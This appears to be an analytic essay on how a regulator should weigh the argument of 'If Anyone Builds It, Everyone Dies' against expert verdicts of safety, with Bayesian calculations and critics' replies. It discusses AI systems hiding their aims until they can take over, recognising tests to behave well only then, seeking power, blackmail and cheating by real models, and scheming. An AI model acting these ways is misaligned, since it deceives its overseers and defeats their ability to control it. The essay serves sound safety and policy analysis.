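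A correlation calculated from test scores might still be wrong for superintelligence. Forecasters get frequent feedback about test scores and can correct a shared mistake, but nobody has had any feedback about whether a superintelligence is safe.

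## Should one unrefuted argument stop superintelligence from being judged safe?

Nobody can yet score experts on their forecasts about superintelligence, so a regulator has to judge an argument for danger by its premises and by how well critics have answered it. Suppose Ana's argument comes from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

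### The argument in four premises

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest that the book could serve as a counter-case to a claim that an AI system is safe enough. They break its argument into four premises:

1. Current methods can produce a superintelligence.
2. Its goals won't be compatible with human survival.
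3. It could overpower anyone who tried to stop it.
4. The first failure would be final, because the system would hide its aims until it was too late to respond.

The argument needs all four premises. Joe Carlsmith's more formal version, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has six premises but covers similar ground. The same reasoning is common among people who worry about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps how speakers on both sides reason, attributes versions of it to 12 of them.

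The book also calls for an international ban, which requires two further premises: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that countries need it now. Barrett and colleagues think the book argues for these far less fully, but a regulator deciding about one system can ignore them.

She can also take the first premise as given, because the company is about to build a superintelligence. This removes a common reason for not worrying. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, suggests that today's projects will probably produce AIs that are superhuman in some respects but far short of a general superintelligence. That may be right, but it doesn't bear on whether a superintelligence would be safe.

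### Would training give it the wrong goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AIs rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as its developers want, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. They compare this with evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but left us with a craving for ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up with a strange goal that coincided with helpfulness during training.

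Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution could shape our motives only through our genes, which contain very little of the information in a brain. Training acts on the whole network directly, so they think training is more like bringing up a child. If everyone in a culture regards lending money at interest as immoral, we can predict with some confidence that a child who grows up there will too. The three run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. Kraus (2025), who has no such stake, adds in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress and change the conditions.

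*The Problem*, MIRI's own statement of the case, grants that training is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both tend to settle on the simplest solution that works, which may not be the one anybody intended. This defends the analogy, but it doesn't tell us how far an AI's goals are likely to stray from the intended ones.

Experiments give some direct evidence. Thorstad describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems learn from more varied data. He also told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI's answer to this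 kind of evidence is that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values it tests for.

The book's online supplement lists worse behaviour by real models, including blackmail and regular cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and resembles ordinary human wrongdoing, not the alien goals the book predicts. That counts against the book's explanation, but it should do little to reassure the regulator, because a superintelligence willing to blackmail people would be dangerous even if its motives were entirely human.

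### From wrong goals to catastrophe

A chess program captures its opponent's pieces without malice, because that helps it win. MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat people similarly, taking resources they need and preventing them from switching it off or building a rival. This prediction relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals tend to share some sub-goals, in this case power.

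Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an AI achieve many different goals, that AIs will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Only the third supports the argument, and it doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would have a wrong goal but might still be harmless. He thinks nobody has shown that training errors will be large enough to make an AI willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

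Defenders of the idea have tended to retreat to weaker claims. The philosopher Gallow objects that an AI with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias towards seeking power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers with a derivation that doesn't depend on which goals are likely, but accepts that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction". *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends the argument as credible but doesn't claim that anyone has shown it to be sound.

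Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that they will, but thinks it may predict little unless we already know what an agent wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence would be such an agent if the third premise is true, so the regulator shouldn't treat the premises as independent. The more easily a badly trained system could take over, the more reason there is to think it would try.

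### Could it win, and could people try again?

MIRI asks us to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as we do, or about two hundred years of thinking every week. It grants that experiments would slow them down. The Argument's reviewer considers this the strongest part of the book, and compares plans to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds' plots to steal cookies.

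Kraus is less sure, because intelligence isn't the same as power. Laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could monitor everything an AI writes. There may also be billions of other capable AIs by then, and some might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if we can't control the goals of one AI, we can't count on the others to take our side.

Some people might survive even a contest with superintelligence that they couldn't win. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an AI with the wrong goals and far more power than people wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe, and looks for conditions that would prevent one, such as rival AIs competing for what people produce. MIRI replies to a similar argument about trade by pointing to horses, which people stopped keeping for work once they had cars. These arguments for survival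 give reasons for hope, but none shows that people would win.

The fourth premise depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and after, when it is strong enough to do so. Safety methods that developers have tested only on weaker AIs must work the first time on stronger ones.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp gap. They expect AIs to spend time in a middle range where, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and where people can notice problems and fix them. They say OpenAI's models became much more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that dragons raised in captivity would roast their owners once they matured, however slowly they grew. As Barnett and colleagues point out, we know nothing about how dragons mature. MIRI's better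 answer is that an AI that wanted to take over would have a reason to behave well until it could, so good behaviour from weaker systems may reveal little about stronger ones.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence for each side. OpenAI's agents did something that training was supposed to prevent. But they were too weak to do lasting harm to humanity, and people found out, so the attack was the kind of early warning that Barnett and colleagues expect.

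### What the replies leave standing

| Premise | State of the dispute | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods can produce a superintelligence | Disputed, but the regulator can take it as given | Whether AI keeps improving as developers scale it up |
| It will have the wrong goals | Disputed. The evolution analogy has a good reply, but the examples of bad behaviour remain | How the goals of trained systems change in new situations |
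| It could overpower people | Unrefuted for a very large gap in ability, and disputed for a modest one | Only parts of it, such as whether monitors catch an AI that is hiding something |
| There is no second chance | Disputed, with little data on either side | Whether safety methods that work on one generation of AI fail on the next |

The argument as a whole is unrefuted, since no reply has persuaded competent critics generally that one of its premises is false. But it is also unproved, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that its defenders would struggle to dismiss all the serious challenges to it.

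How much this matters depends on what the regulator wants to conclude. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90 percent unless governments act aggressively. Three premises remain once the company has built the system, and for them to make disaster 90 percent likely, each would need a probability of about 97 percent, given the ones before it. The state of the dispute doesn't support that much confidence in any of the three.

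A critic who gives each of the three premises only a 50 percent chance must still put the probability of disaster at 12.5 percent or more. To lower this argument's contribution to one in 1,000, the critic would have to give each premise about a 10 percent chance. So Yudkowsky and Soares could be badly overconfident and still have given the regulator enough reason to refuse.

### What 99.9 percent confidence would take

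Suppose the regulator may approve the system only if her credence that it is safe is at least 99.9 percent. When the forty experts all relied on the same evidence, which misleads one time in five, their verdicts supported a credence of at most 80 percent. She would therefore have to refuse permission even without Ana's argument.

The forty verdicts would be enough only if their shared evidence were much more reliable. If the regulator starts with even odds and the evidence misleads with probability m, a lopsided vote for "safe" puts the odds of safety at about (1 − m) / m. These odds reach 999 to 1 when m is one in 1,000. If Ana's unrefuted argument then divides the odds by 5, they have to start at 4,995 to 1 to end at 999 to 1, so the evidence may mislead only about once in 5,000 cases.

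| How often the shared evidence misleads | Credence in safety from the vote | Credence after an argument with a ratio of 5 against safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 1 time in 5,000 | 0.9998 | 0.999 |

These figures are illustrative. The last column also assumes that the forty hadn't already allowed for Ana's argument when they voted.

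The reliability of the shared evidence matters most. Reducing its error rate from one in five to one in 1,000 multiplies the odds of safety by about 250. Ana's argument divides those odds by 5, and another forty experts would hardly change them. The starting odds matter too. If the regulator began at 9 to 1 in favour of safety, it could accept evidence that misleads once in 112 cases without the argument, or once in 556 with it.

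She has to worry about an unsafe system passing the safety tests. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsafe systems would pass, she would need to test about 3,000 of them and see none pass. For fewer than 1 in 5,000, she would need to test about 15,000. Nobody has even one unsafe superintelligence to test, so any claim that the tests are this reliable has to rest on theory or on results from weaker systems.

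### Where the required credence comes from

Whether 99.9 percent is the right standard depends on what the regulator would lose by approving an unsafe system and by refusing a safe one, not on anything about the experts or the argument.

In a simple model, a future with safe superintelligence is worth 10,000 points, a disaster is worth nothing, and each year of delay costs one point. If the regulator could wait ten years and then be certain of a safe system, waiting would be worth 9,990 points. Building now is worth 10,000 times her credence in safety, so she should approve only if that credence is above 99.9 percent. Other assumptions about what happens if she refuses give very different standards:

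| If she refuses | Credence required to approve | Decision at 0.80, without Ana's argument | Decision at 0.44, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company waits ten years and then builds a system that is certainly safe | 99.9 percent | Refuse | Refuse |
| The company waits ten years and then builds one that is 90 percent likely to be safe | 89.9 percent | Refuse | Refuse |
| Nobody ever builds one, and the future is worth half as much as with a safe one | 50 percent | Approve | Refuse |
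| A rival builds an equally risky one six months later | None | Approve | Approve |

Ana's argument changes the decision only in the third row. In the first two, the evidence for safety is too weak even without it, and in the last, refusing achieves nothing. That last case is plausible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is why they want an agreement that covers every country.

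They also acknowledge that a halt would deprive people of useful AI, make the United States give up its technological lead, and require enforcement powers that could help authoritarian governments. But they consider a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The regulator's standard allows a risk of at most 0.1 percent, which is a hundredth of 10 percent.

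A standard of 99.9 percent is still short of proof. Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement on Superintelligence, complained that he couldn't see how research would continue if someone first had to prove superintelligence safe. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, replied that nobody can ever prove this, and that developers should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things, because not building it also has large downsides.

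The regulator should choose the standard before she weighs the evidence. Otherwise she could lower it for a company she trusts, or raise it after reading a book that frightened her.

### Would every crank have a veto?

If one unrefuted argument can block a project that forty experts support, a crank might be able to block anything. Someone could claim that the machine will set off the world's volcanoes, and the claim would go unrefuted because nobody would bother to reply.

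But an argument that hardly anyone has examined may, as before, have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Suppose the regulator has excellent evidence that a system is safe and puts the odds at 1,999 to 1. The crank's argument would lower those odds to about 1,800 to 1, and it would need a ratio of more than 2 to lower them below the standard. Predicting a bigger disaster wouldn't help the crank either, if the regulator has already settled what is at stake.

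A good argument can also stop being a reason to block a project once someone answers it. The former British defence secretary Des Browne gives an example in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. They did the calculations, concluded that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that no one has done the same for superintelligence.

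The objection still has some force when the regulator's confidence is barely above her standard, since even a weak argument could then push it below. This is a drawback of demanding so much confidence, but she can reduce it by asking for evidence that puts her well above the standard.

### Would the arguments ever run out?

Critics could refute Ana's argument and find that she has another. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the statement iabied is true even if the book iabied is*, says that the book's main claim would hold even if more than 95 percent of its specific arguments were wrong, because developers have to solve many separate problems at once. The company may fairly ask what would ever satisfy someone who argues this way.

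The post's logic has some merit. If a system is safe only when developers have solved 20 independent problems, and they have a 95 percent chance of solving each, their chance of solving all 20 is 36 percent. But we need separate evidence that the problems are independent. Several seem to depend on the same assumption, that AIs will seek power, and a good argument against that assumption would weaken the case for each of them.

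The best answer to the company is that refuting arguments should strengthen its case for safety. The earlier calculation implies that critics refute a much-studied argument 50 percent of the time if the system is unsafe and 90 percent of the time if it is safe, so a refutation multiplies the odds of safety by 1.8. Starting from a credence of 80 percent, one refutation would raise it to 88 percent. Refuting ten equally serious, independent arguments would raise it to 99.93 percent, enough for approval.

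Refuting an argument that was always going to fail would count for almost nothing, so the company couldn't pass by refuting weak arguments. Ana couldn't delay the company by producing them either. The regulator could set a closing date for arguments and reopen the case only for a new argument that didn't depend on premises she had already considered.

### What if nothing could count against the argument?

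Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about present AIs, because bad behavior confirms it and good behavior can be explained as pretense. They compare it to the theory that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which nobody should believe even though the cookies fit it perfectly.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Ana can't count both good and bad behaviour in her favour. Suppose 30 percent of unsafe systems misbehave during testing and 10 percent of safe ones do. Misbehaviour then triples the odds that a system is unsafe, and a clean record multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently say that good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, but not that it is no evidence.

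However, the objection also weakens the case for safety. If an unsafe superintelligence would pass every test as reliably as a safe one, passing is not evidence of safety. Suppose the regulator initially sees a 5 percent chance that training will produce a system that behaves well only until it can take over. Passed tests can't lower that estimate, which is fifty times the risk she is allowed to accept.

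We can dismiss the worry that a colleague's cookies are poisoned because we have long experience of colleagues and hardly any of them are murderers. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. Barnett and colleagues can argue that the 5 percent should be much lower because present AIs so rarely seem to plot against us, but MIRI says these systems reveal little about stronger ones.

Testing the argument's premises instead of its conclusion would resolve this problem. Developers could give a model a hidden aim and see whether people who don't know about it can find it. If they nearly always succeeded, even with the most capable models, the claim that a system could hide its aims would become less plausible. If Ana refused to name any result from such tests that would change her mind, the regulator should give her argument little weight.

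### What earns a lone argument weight

A lone argument deserves weight against a large majority when its premises are specific enough to be proven wrong and able people have seriously tried and failed to refute it. It deserves the most weight when it also exposes a flaw in evidence that the majority shares.

Suppose every safe system passes the company's tests, and so does one unsafe system in 1,000. With even starting odds, a pass gives odds of 1,000 to 1, just enough for approval. Ana then explains how a system could recognise the tests and behave well only during them. The regulator's reviewers think there is just a 10 percent chance that she is right, but if she is, half of all unsafe systems would pass. The overall chance that an unsafe system passes is now:

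0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051

The regulator's credence in safety falls to about 95 percent. Even if the reviewers gave Ana only a 1 percent chance of being right, credence would fall to 99.4 percent, which is still too low. The forty verdicts don't help, since they all depend on the tests. An argument like this needs no separate likelihood ratio, because it changes the value of the evidence behind the verdicts.

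The book meets these criteria unevenly. Barnett and colleagues complain that it never sets out its premises clearly. The Argument's reviewer finds two premises that it barely defends: that nobody could soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Philosophers have examined the claim about power-seeking closely, but the debate over the gap between weak and strong AIs still consists largely of analogies. The best reason to give the book weight is its warning that tests on AIs too weak to take over may not apply to an AI that could. If the forty rely on such tests, that warning bears on all their verdicts.

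### One argument for safety against forty warnings

If instead forty experts called the system unsafe and one had an unrefuted argument that it was safe, the regulator should ask the same questions about the argument's premises, its critics and the evidence it challenges.

Some popular arguments would fail early. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses what it calls the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, serious risks from AI come from human recklessness, bad judgment or malice, so we needn't make a special effort to prevent a disaster caused by superintelligence. This gives the regulator no reason to think that a superintelligence would be safe once it was built, though it may describe today's AI well.

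Google DeepMind has argued more specifically that its Gemini 2.5 model couldn't cause severe harm within Google by scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it. Barrett and colleagues considered whether an imaginary robotics company could rely on this argument to use the model. They found serious challenges they couldn't answer, partly because the argument assumed oversight like Google's. They eventually changed the decision from whether to use the model to whether to invest in better controls. They could see where the argument stopped applying because its assumptions were explicit.

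A lone argument for safety could still deserve a lot of weight. If the forty had all relied on the comparison with evolution, Barnett and colleagues' reply would challenge evidence they all shared. But even if the reply succeeded completely and made the forty verdicts worthless, the regulator would only return to the even odds she started with. To approve the system, she would still need evidence that was 999 times as likely if the system was safe as if it was unsafe, and refuting one argument for danger wouldn't supply that.
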